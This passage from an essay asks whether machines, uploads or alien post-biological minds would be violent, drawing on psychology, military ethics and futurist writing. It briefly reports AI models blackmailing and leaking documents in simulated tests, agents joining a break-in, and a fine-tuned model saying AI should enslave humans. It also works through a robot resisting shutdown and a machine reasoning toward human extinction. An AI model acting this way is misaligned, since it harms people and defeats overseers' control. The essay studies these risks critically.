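| What the volunteer did | Just before the act | Just after the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed the pretend violence | +75 | +47 |
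| Watched it | +34 | +10 |
| Made innocent movements | +29 | −28 |

Resistance was significantly higher in people who performed the violence than in either of the other groups, and the gap was already there while they waited to perform the first act. This suggests that imagined pain isn't the whole explanation, because it should have made watching the violence as stressful as performing it.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. The researchers excluded 33 people from the bodily measurements, mostly because of faulty equipment or mistakes. People who performed the violence and people who watched it reported equally bad moods afterwards. Shooting a stranger in the face at a scientist's request may also be more embarrassing than watching, which could explain some of the difference in their bodily responses.

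Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue that this dislike of the act also strongly influences what people condemn. The dislike may come from experience. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* describes a kind of learning that attaches a negative value to actions that turned out badly before, even when the person knows they are harmless now. Developers do something loosely similar when they penalise a model for harmful outputs, so a machine might acquire such an aversion without evolving.

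However, Cushman and colleagues point out that signing a torture order or pressing the button that drops a bomb may not trigger the aversion, because neither looks or feels like violence. Almost everything an AI agent does on a computer is like pressing a button. It could delete a hospital's patient records with the same command it uses to clear old files. An aversion to violent-looking acts would therefore do little to stop the agent, which would have to care what happens to the patients.

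### What psychopathy suggests

The psychologist James Blair proposed that people have a *violence inhibition mechanism*, an innate brake that responds to signs of distress. The idea comes from animal behavior. A dog that is winning a fight may stop when its opponent bares its throat, and Blair thought that a sad or frightened face has a similar effect on people. A toddler who hits her brother and sees him cry feels bad, and after a few times she feels bad at the mere thought of hitting him. Blair traced psychopathy to a fault in this mechanism, according to *The Psychopath*, a review in Metapsychology of a book by Blair.

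The theory predicts that people unmoved by distress should find it harder to distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting, from breaches of convention, such as wearing the wrong clothes. Healthy children can do this from about the age of three. Blair's early work with psychopathic offenders confirmed the prediction, but in 2012 Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tested a larger group of offenders and found that overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they drew the distinction. Psychopaths may therefore know what is wrong and not care, a combination that is possible in machines according to the orthogonality thesis.

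Research on dementia also suggests that restraint can vary independently of intelligence. In *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, people with less empathic concern were less averse to harming others. Harm aversion had no detectable relationship with executive function, the ability to plan and control one's thinking, though a weak relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of a few dozen people.

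Psychopathy is a partial test of how intelligent minds behave with little fear or empathy. Woodworth and Porter's *In Cold Blood* (2002) examined homicides by 125 prisoners. It classed a killing as primarily instrumental if the killer planned it for some gain and was not driven by strong emotion. This described 93.3% of the killings by psychopaths and 48.4% of the rest. *A Link between Psychopathy Affect and Instrumentality in Homicide* (2022) covered 452 homicides and found that callousness and lack of remorse in particular predicted instrumental killing.

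Woodworth and Porter's percentages give the split between planned and impulsive killings, but not how often psychopaths kill. Suppose a population of ordinary people commits 100 killings, 48 planned and 52 impulsive. Psychopaths commit about 14 planned killings for every impulsive one. A population of psychopaths could reach that ratio with 48 planned killings and only three or four impulsive ones, which would halve the total. It could also reach it with 52 impulsive killings and about 730 planned ones, which would make the total nearly eight times as large.

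Prisoners are also a selected group, which leaves out callous people who never kill anyone or never get caught. Psychopaths' general tendency to violence seems to have more to do with impulsiveness and an antisocial way of life than with coldness. They also keep most other human drives, and may kill for money, sex or revenge, none of which a machine would necessarily want.

The point that best applies to machines comes from Metapsychology's review. Psychopaths use violence to get what they want when they lack more acceptable means, so how violent they are depends partly on their intelligence and social position. Likewise, a machine that could buy its electricity would have little reason to seize a power station. But if seizing one became easier than buying power, the machine would have no distaste for violence to overcome.

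### The case for soldiers without fear

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks robots' lack of human emotions could save lives in war. People would still send the robots to fight, but the robots would choose when to shoot, so their behaviour is relevant to comparing biological and non-biological minds. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he claims only that they could behave better than soldiers do, not that they would behave perfectly.

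His main reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. When a car comes too fast towards a soldier at a checkpoint, he may die if he waits to find out whether it contains a bomb or a family running late. A robot could wait, because its commander can accept losing it. It would also feel no anger when the enemy destroyed the robot beside it.

Arkin adds that stress makes people fit new information to what they already expect, which may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots could have better sensors than people and combine more information before firing. In mixed teams, they could also report soldiers who broke the laws of war.

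He supports the comparison with a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, the survey covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines.

| View | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
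| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |

More than a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade or obtain important information. About 10% admitted to unnecessarily hitting or kicking a non-combatant or damaging property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels.

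An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops with such thoughts had not acted on them, and credited their leaders and training. Perhaps none of them tortured anyone, but one in ten said they had mistreated somebody or destroyed property. It is less clear that anger was to blame. Combat makes people angry, and troops who saw more of it also behaved worse, so removing the anger might not halve the abuse.

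Training can also improve soldiers' conduct. MDedge's *Iraqi Civilians Hit Hard by Suicide Bombs* describes a programme that used clips from popular films to teach battlefield ethics to an infantry brigade. Afterwards, soldiers said they treated non-combatants better and were more willing to report comrades for misconduct, though they may have described themselves too favourably.

The weakest part of Arkin's case is his claim that people's reasons for killing civilians in war are alien to AI research and will probably remain so. That is plausible for revenge and the lust for power, but he also lists killing civilians to help win the war and killing them because they might become fighters later. A calm agent could arrive at either reason if it wanted to win badly enough.

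### Judgement and cheaper wars

Sharkey's *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012) argues that robots cannot identify whom they may lawfully attack. Israel's Harpy weapon circles until it detects an unfamiliar radar signal, then dives at the source. It cannot distinguish an anti-aircraft battery's radar from one on a school roof. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that soldiers must understand a person's intentions to distinguish a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, and that a robot could not do this.

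Some of this has dated, since Sharkey expected only limited visual discrimination within fifty years and AI systems can already describe a photograph in considerable detail. But describing a scene is easier than judging intentions during a battle, where people are trying to deceive the machine.

Sharkey's point about proportionality would hold even if sensors improved. Software can recommend a different bomb, so that a strike near a school kills 50 children instead of 200. Somebody still has to decide whether the target is worth the death of any children, and he thinks that person must be a commander who can be held responsible. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, goes further and argues that people have a duty not to hand over the decision to kill, because human rights require a person to consider each case. This would rule out even a robot that made fewer mistakes than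 soldiers. Arkin would presumably object that more civilians would then die from human error.

Fear and reluctance also protect people from soldiers. Sharkey notes in *Killing Made Easy* that weapons used from a distance overcome both the fear of being killed and the resistance to killing. Sharkey (2012) cites the army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15–20% of American riflemen in the Second World War were able or willing to fire. Arkin also cites Marshall as evidence of how hard it is to make people fight. Historians have since questioned Marshall's evidence for these numbers. If he was even roughly right, an army of robots would lack a restraint that once kept most riflemen from shooting at anyone, including civilians.

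Asaro also warns that governments may start wars more readily if their own soldiers don't risk death. In Fearon's terms, when fighting does less harm to one side, there are fewer deals that both sides prefer to war. Suppose, as a made-up example, that robots reduce civilian deaths in each war by 40%. If the number of wars doubles, total civilian deaths rise by 20%, since 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Robots reduce the total only if the number of wars rises by less than two thirds. Arkin deals mainly with conduct during a war, so total civilian deaths could rise even if he is right about how robots would behave in battle.

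Robots could also start fights that no government wanted. Asaro compares the danger to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs accelerated a 9% fall in the Dow Jones index.

### Building restraints into machines

Arkin doesn't think rules are enough. With Patrick Ulam, he designed an artificial version of guilt, a number that rises when an attack does more damage than expected. As it rises, the system disables more of the robot's weapons. Sharkey compares Arkin's treatment of emotion to a thermostat that keeps the residents of a care home warm, which nobody would call ethical. He is right that "ethical" is the wrong word, but the system could still limit harm. The more practical problem is that the number rises only if the robot detects the damage.

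Other researchers want machines to have something at stake. In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose robots that are made partly of soft, vulnerable materials and must keep their own condition within safe limits, as a body does. They think this could give a robot something like feelings. They suggest the robot would behave well towards others if its designers also tied its feelings to those of others.

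Christov-Moore and colleagues make the argument more urgently in *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023). They think current work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise and imitate emotion but not to feel it, which risks producing sociopaths. Their remedy is also artificial vulnerability. Evidence from psychopathy gives them some support, since understanding other people doesn't seem to be enough to make someone kind.

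Vulnerability alone isn't enough either. A crocodile can be hurt, but it feels nothing for the zebra. A machine that can be hurt also has a reason to defend itself. With the earlier invented figures, the coffee robot accepted a 10% risk of shutdown when resisting carried a penalty of 0.10. Suppose that this penalty is its concern for the people it would wrong. If the robot also regards being switched off as an injury, and wants to avoid it as much as it wants to fetch the coffee, it gains 0.20 by resisting instead of 0.10, so it resists. Its concern for people would have to rise from 0.10 to at least 0.19 for it to accept the risk again.

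Designers who make a machine vulnerable would therefore need to make its concern for others grow at least as fast as its concern for itself. Evolution did this with parents' concern for their own children, but not very well with concern between strangers.

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton proposed that developers try to give AI "maternal instincts". He said that a baby controlling its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted that he didn't know how to give AI these instincts. The proposal is appealing because a mother who has them wouldn't want to lose them, so a superintelligent machine with the same concern for us might choose to keep it.

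Maternal care has disadvantages as a model, though. Mothers constantly overrule small children for the children's own good, and a mother bear may attack people who come near her cubs. A machine that felt this way about its user might overrule the user and endanger everyone else.

LeCun, who expects machines without evolved drives to be harmless by default, responded by recommending built-in guardrails, including empathy and submission to humans. He compared these guardrails to animal instincts. So he and Hinton now agree that designers should put something like a social instinct into machines, although they disagree about what a machine would do without it.

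### Can trained values do the work of empathy?

Nobody has built the vulnerable or motherly machines these researchers describe. Current systems have rules and trained values, and evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that these restrain harm, but not reliably. In Anthropic's simulated office, explicit prohibitions made Claude Opus 4's blackmail less common but didn't end it. The model rarely leaked blueprints when its assigned goal was to follow ethical principles.

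These two tests don't show that general values work better than rules, because the prohibitions in the blackmail test conflicted with a goal that favoured harm. In the other test, ethics was the goal, so much less conflicted with it. Empathy is useful in people because it can stop them when they badly want something else.

Trained values can also be easy to damage. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without warning the user. The examples contained nothing about violence or humanity's place in the world. Yet on a selected set of unrelated questions, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason,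 such as a computer security class.

The model seems to have learned what sort of character would betray a user, as well as how to write bad code. This could also help safety, since training in honest work might strengthen decency in general. But it takes a disease such as dementia, which affects one person at a time, to remove an adult's empathy, whereas anyone with access to a model can retrain it in this way, and every copy made afterwards will have the same fault.

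Even undamaged values don't determine how an agent will act. Some copies of the same models joined the attack on Hugging Face while others refused, and the agent that vetoed an email it considered manipulative didn't object to the break-in. The email had a recipient who might feel deceived, whereas the break-in consisted of commands and file names.

Blair's brake is triggered by distress in a face or a cry, which an agent working through a computer rarely sees or hears. Even a machine with real empathy would have little to respond to unless its designers made sure it could find out whom its actions were hurting.

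## Would uploaded humans or post-biological civilisations be more peaceful?

An upload, a software copy of a particular human brain, would have that person's empathy without designers having to add it, but it would also have that person's temper. It could keep every human drive while escaping ageing and, with backups, most of the risk of death. Humans always have both the drives and the mortality, so uploads could help to separate the two as causes of violence. The main explanations of violence make different predictions about uploads.

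| Explanation of violence | What changes for an upload | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved drives | Nothing, since the copy includes rage and jealousy | About as violent as the person copied |
| Fear of death | A backup offers survival | Less violent, if the upload regards its backup as itself |
| Short prospects | It doesn't age | Fewer reckless fights |
| Goals that need resources | It needs computers instead of food | No more peaceful |
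| Failed bargaining | It loses less in a fight and can multiply quickly | More wars |

The second prediction is less certain than it seems. In an interview with Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the economist Robin Hanson says that uploads would inherit mostly the same range of desires as humans, including some that no longer serve a purpose. An upload with backups in several cities might still dread death, just as some people are terrified of flying even though they know the plane is safe.

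Uploads would think much as we do, so the misunderstandings that Goldstein expects between humans and AI would be less likely. But people would still have reason to fear how quickly uploads could multiply.

Researchers could test some of these explanations directly on uploads. They could start two copies from the same file, give only one a backup, and put both into the same quarrel. They could also edit a third copy to remove its anger. The experiment would be cruel if uploads can suffer, but no study of ordinary people could hold personality so constant.

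### Hanson's society of copies

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, applies economics and other established sciences to a future society of uploads, which he calls "ems". He describes many of his conclusions as weak guesses. His ems mostly live in virtual reality, without intense hunger, cold or illness. They still face scarcity, because their computers, energy and cooling cost money, and workers are so easy to copy that wages fall until most ems can barely afford to exist.

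Employers copy the best workers, so most ems descend from about a thousand people. All the copies of one person form a *clan*. An em often makes a copy, called a *spur*, that works for a few hours and then ends. Ems see this more as choosing not to remember an afternoon than as dying, and they fear the death of a single copy much less than we fear death. They do fear mind theft, because a thief could torture a stolen copy.

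Hanson expects ems to be more peaceful, cooperative and law-abiding than people today. The difference he predicts seems to come more from selection and law than from the loss of biology. Competition favours people who work well with others, and clans control their members because the law holds each clan liable for what its members do. Biological humans selected in the same way and living under the same law might also be unusually peaceful.

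The economist Bryan Caplan disagrees about how ems would treat biological humans. Like LeCun and Zador, he thinks the danger comes from human traits. He argues in Econlib (2016) that AI with a robot-like psychology would leave biological humans in charge, but that human-like ems would probably do terrible things to the first humans they met.

His argument depends on speed. Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human, so it lives through nearly three years in one of our days. Suppose, with invented figures, that each 30-year generation of ems has a 1% chance of starting a war with humans. About 33 generations pass in one of our years, and the chance of at least one war in that time is

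1 − 0.99³³ ≈ 28%

After two years it is about 49%. But this assumes that the risk never falls, and institutions that had kept the peace for 20 generations might be good at keeping it.

Hanson acknowledges that humans and retired ems might look like easy targets for theft. He thinks the laws that powerful ems use to keep peace among themselves could also protect the weak, much as laws often do today. That is plausible but not guaranteed, because slave-owning societies protected owners' property while treating other people as property.

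### Does peace inside a group spread beyond it?

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects copies to form much tighter groups than Hanson's clans. He calls a group of related uploads a *superorganism* if its members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

He first argues that a superorganism would be more productive. An employer could save an upload when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. A copy that cared mainly about itself would want to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion. Regular deletion would also stop different experiences from making the copies' values diverge. Once competition had pushed wages down to the cost of computing, even a modest advantage would let a superorganism outbid everybody else for hardware.

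Some people might accept these terms. Shulman cites a survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third believed, or leaned towards believing, that the traveller survives. Someone with that view might think being deleted and replaced by a copy made last night was no worse than forgetting an evening.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that shared values take a lot of effort to maintain. They are usually stronger within a firm than within a nation, and stronger within one brain than across a species, partly because separate parts adapt to different conditions. Short-lived copies can't adapt much to their jobs, and copies that do adapt become hard to merge again. He thinks property, contracts and trade would secure most of the benefits with less effort. This is a good objection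 to the idea that one superorganism would absorb everybody, but Hanson accepts that copies with the same training would coordinate somewhat better. Even fairly small groups of such copies could fight one another.

Shulman gives the example of a surprise attack that would completely destroy a rival power but provoke retaliation that would kill 90% of the attacker's population. For people who care about their own lives, attacking would be a disaster. A superorganism could regard the loss as ordinary deletion and replace the dead on hardware it captured. Hanson thinks an em economy might double every month or so, mainly by adding ems. At that rate, the attacker could regrow from a tenth of its former size in 3.3 doublings, or under four months.

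Argentine ants are a real example of peace within groups alongside fierce fighting between them. They form *supercolonies*, networks of nests whose members move freely among them. Hayasaka, Kato and colleagues (2023), in *Undesirable dispersal via a river pathway of a single Argentine ant supercolony*, put five ants from each of two places in a dish and scored the most hostile behaviour in ten minutes, from 0 for ignoring each other to 4 for prolonged fighting. Ants from different parts of one supercolony in the Japanese city of Nara scored 0 in every trial. Against three other supercolonies, the Nara ants averaged between 3.90 and 3.95, with 522 trials against each. According to *The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles*, ants at the border between supercolonies are more aggressive to each other than ants from distant places that have never met, because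 past fights make them more hostile.

Wars between ant colonies don't show that superorganisms would have to fight, because ants can't sign treaties. But if Wrangham is right, people are far calmer than chimpanzees within their groups and about as deadly between them, which is a milder version of the ants' pattern. Hanson himself suggests, in a passage quoted by Econlib, that ems among other clans might feel like emissaries from a foreign land.

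Merging groups does reduce the number of possible wars. Suppose a population forms *n* equal groups, any two of which have the same chance of going to war in a given year, and each war kills the same share of both sides. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible wars, each involving 2/*n* of the population, so expected deaths are proportional to *n* − 1. Merging 1,000 clans into ten superorganisms would therefore cut expected deaths by a factor of 111. But if a war between clans killed 1% of those involved, and a war between superorganisms killed 95% on average (all of one side and 90% of the other, as in Shulman's example), the benefit would disappear if two superorganisms were only 17% more likely to go to war than two clans.

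Shulman also describes how copies could prevent such wars. Two powers that distrust each other could each contribute copies to a joint inspection team. The team would run inside software that both sides could examine, and it could send only short, public messages. Regularly restoring its members to their saved state would stop them from carrying military secrets home. Each side could then let inspectors look almost anywhere, which would solve much of the commitment problem.

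If many superorganisms joined, they could form what Bostrom calls a *singleton*, a single authority able to control the whole world. Shulman says it could ban weapons of mass destruction or enforce a liberal constitution, but it could also create an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Under such a regime, there would be no wars between groups, but also no rival to stop the government from killing its subjects.

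Computer security may matter more than temperament to whether uploads are peaceful. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that uploads would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if it were easy to steal. They also think it would be safer for uploads to arrive early, while computers are slower and the effects would be more gradual. The bargaining model also implies that gradual change is safer than sudden change.

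### Dietrich's better machines

In *After the Humans are Gone*, the philosopher Dietrich (2007) proposes building machines that keep our art, science and best moral ideas without our vices, and then letting humanity die out. He blames evolution for much of the harm that ordinary people do, including rape and child abuse. He says the best predictor of whether somebody will abuse or kill a child is whether the child has a stepfather, and compares this with male langur monkeys, which kill their predecessor's infants when they take over a troop. He thinks moral education will either fail or require draconian measures. He also points out that people are driving other species to extinction.

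This evidence falls well short of showing that we are incurable. Even if having a stepfather is the best available predictor of abuse, the great majority of stepfathers can be harmless. Evolved behaviour can also respond strongly to circumstances. Daly and Wilson, whose work on stepfathers Dietrich cites, found that the rate of killing varied enormously between places. If a change of circumstances can prevent most killings, people could become much less violent without going extinct.

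Dietrich thinks the chances of building good machines are "modestly high". He believes that the mind is a kind of computation, so researchers will eventually discover its algorithms and can then remove at least some of those responsible for bad behaviour. But developers train today's AI on human writing without first finding the algorithms of the human mind, so they don't know which ones to remove to prevent cruelty. Our virtues and vices may also be hard to separate. A father's love for his children and his indifference to his neighbour's may both come from a single preference for his own, so making machines that treat all beings with equal favour, as Dietrich wants, might remove the love as well as the indifference.

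He gives one example of a moral truth to build in, that it is normally wrong to harm another being. He says "normally" because he expects that some machines will be bad and others will have to deal with them. But police, soldiers and murderers disagree about what counts as an exception, and a designer would have to settle that question for cases nobody has imagined. The machine would then have to follow the rule, but in Anthropic's simulated office, Claude Opus 4 often leaked confidential documents after its instructions had prohibited it. The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* accepts that one can imagine rational machines free of fear, pride and greed, but calls making them "no easy task".

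In Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything to Be an Alien*, the philosopher Susan Schneider adds that a superintelligent machine could rewrite its moral programming. This is a serious problem if the machine only obeys rules it doesn't care about, but less so if it holds the values itself, because, as Bostrom argues, an agent usually has reason to protect its final goals. Good values might therefore be stable, but the machine would have the same reason to protect values its designers got wrong.

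Dietrich's essay shows how good intentions could go wrong. He argues that humanity should end because of the suffering humans cause, though he wants people to choose this themselves. A machine that accepted his reasoning but cared less about consent could decide to hasten human extinction. It could do so without hatred or greed if it believed the world would be better without us and interpreted "normally" broadly.

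### Minds older than ours

Some writers think other civilisations may already have replaced their biological minds with machines. Steven J. Dick, a former chief historian of NASA, calls this a *post-biological universe*. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, he bases the idea on the probable ages of technological civilisations and on cultural evolution, meaning changes in the knowledge and technology that each generation passes to the next. Cultural evolution is much faster than biological evolution, so a civilisation far older than ours has had plenty of time to build AI and hand over to it. Yet people searching for extraterrestrial intelligence typically assume it is biological.

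Dick admits in an article that his case lacks "deductive rigour", and adds that the case for the existence of extraterrestrials lacks it too. In *The Postbiological Universe* (2006), he calls cultural evolution "unpredictable in its outcome". His argument is about what old minds are made of, so it gives no reason to expect them to be gentle or aggressive. If anything, unpredictable change over millions of years makes it harder to infer their motives from ours.

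Schneider argues that an encounter with alien AI could be even more dangerous than one with biological aliens, who might themselves be hostile. Futurism's *The Goals of Extraterrestrial AI May “Conflict With Those of Biological Life”* quotes her as saying that such AI may have goals that conflict with those of biological life, as well as vastly superior intelligence and much greater durability. Only the first reason concerns what the AI would want, and she presents it as a possibility. The others concern its power. Together they justify caution, but they don't show that post-biological minds are usually hostile. Schneider's *Alien Minds* (2009) also sets out some goals that superintelligent aliens would probably have.

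### Would machines want a cool planet too?

In *Novacene* (2019), the scientist James Lovelock made a more hopeful prediction about machines on Earth. He argued that they would share our interest in keeping the planet cool, so they would have a reason to preserve living things, which help regulate its temperature. His argument doesn't require the machines to be kind, because they would protect life out of self-interest.

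Computers need cooling, but the heat removed from them warms their surroundings. In Hanson's em cities, cooling pipes take up about as much space as the computers and draw in rivers of iced water, and the waste heat sends hot winds into the clouds. Computers in a refrigerated building can keep running on a planet too hot to grow wheat.

Machines that wanted the whole planet cool might cool it in a way that didn't suit us. A giant sunshade could lower the temperature while starving plants of light, and a frozen Earth would be excellent for computers. Machines might also stop needing the planet. According to Universe Today, Dick suggests that people looking for alien robots consider what environments they can tolerate and what resources exist beyond planets. Machines that moved into space might leave us alone, but they would no longer have Lovelock's reason to look after us.

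People have heated the planet even though they have a much stronger interest in keeping it cool than machines would. They did so because each polluter gets the benefit of burning fuel while everyone shares the damage. Machines with separate owners or goals could face the same problem.

### Which civilisations would last and spread?

Selection might make old civilisations peaceful. A civilisation that settles its disputes violently may destroy itself soon after inventing weapons powerful enough to do so, so those that survive for a million years would mostly be peaceful. However, natural selection could favour whoever spreads fastest, because colonies could differ in traits that affect how fast they spread and pass those traits on to new colonies, which would meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection.

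Shulman, drawing on earlier work by Hanson, describes a race between colonisers in which the winners spend almost everything they find on travelling faster. They "burn the cosmic commons", leaving little for lives worth living. Bostrom (2004) likewise warns in *The Future of Human Evolution* that unchecked evolution could go on producing complex, intelligent organisation while eliminating what we value. Neither outcome requires aggression, since a coloniser could destroy an inhabited planet just to get its metal.

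An invented example shows how the two kinds of selection can have opposite effects. Suppose 500 violent and 500 peaceful civilisations develop powerful weapons. If 90% of the violent ones and 10% of the peaceful ones destroy themselves, 50 violent and 450 peaceful civilisations remain, so 90% of the survivors are peaceful. Now suppose each violent survivor expands to occupy 20 star systems, while each peaceful one stays in its home system. Violent civilisations then hold 1,000 of the 1,450 inhabited systems, or 69%, so a traveller who visited one of these systems at random would probably find a violent civilisation, even though most civilisations are peaceful.

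A peaceful civilisation could spread widely, and cooperation at home might help it do so. The Argentine ants' internal peace is part of why they are such successful invaders. A violent civilisation might be too busy with civil wars to build starships. But one that has settled many stars is hard to destroy in one war, just as an upload with backups is hard to kill, so self-destruction can remove violent civilisations only if it happens before they spread. Shulman thinks a singleton could prevent the race to colonise, but it would probably have to form before the colonists scattered.

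No observation yet shows which kind of selection is stronger, because nobody has confirmed any civilisation except ours. An empty-looking sky fits the idea that violent civilisations destroy themselves and peaceful ones stay quiet, but it also fits technological civilisations being too rare for any to have reached us. It is only weak evidence against fast colonisers being both common and ancient. If colonisers had taken over the solar system long ago, humans would probably never have evolved, so we could expect to find ourselves somewhere they hadn't reached even if they held much of the universe.

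If Dick is right that the oldest minds are machines living far from any planet, astronomers may also have been looking for the wrong thing. Even a signal from such machines would show only that they had survived long enough to send it, whether by making peace with their neighbours or by getting rid of them.
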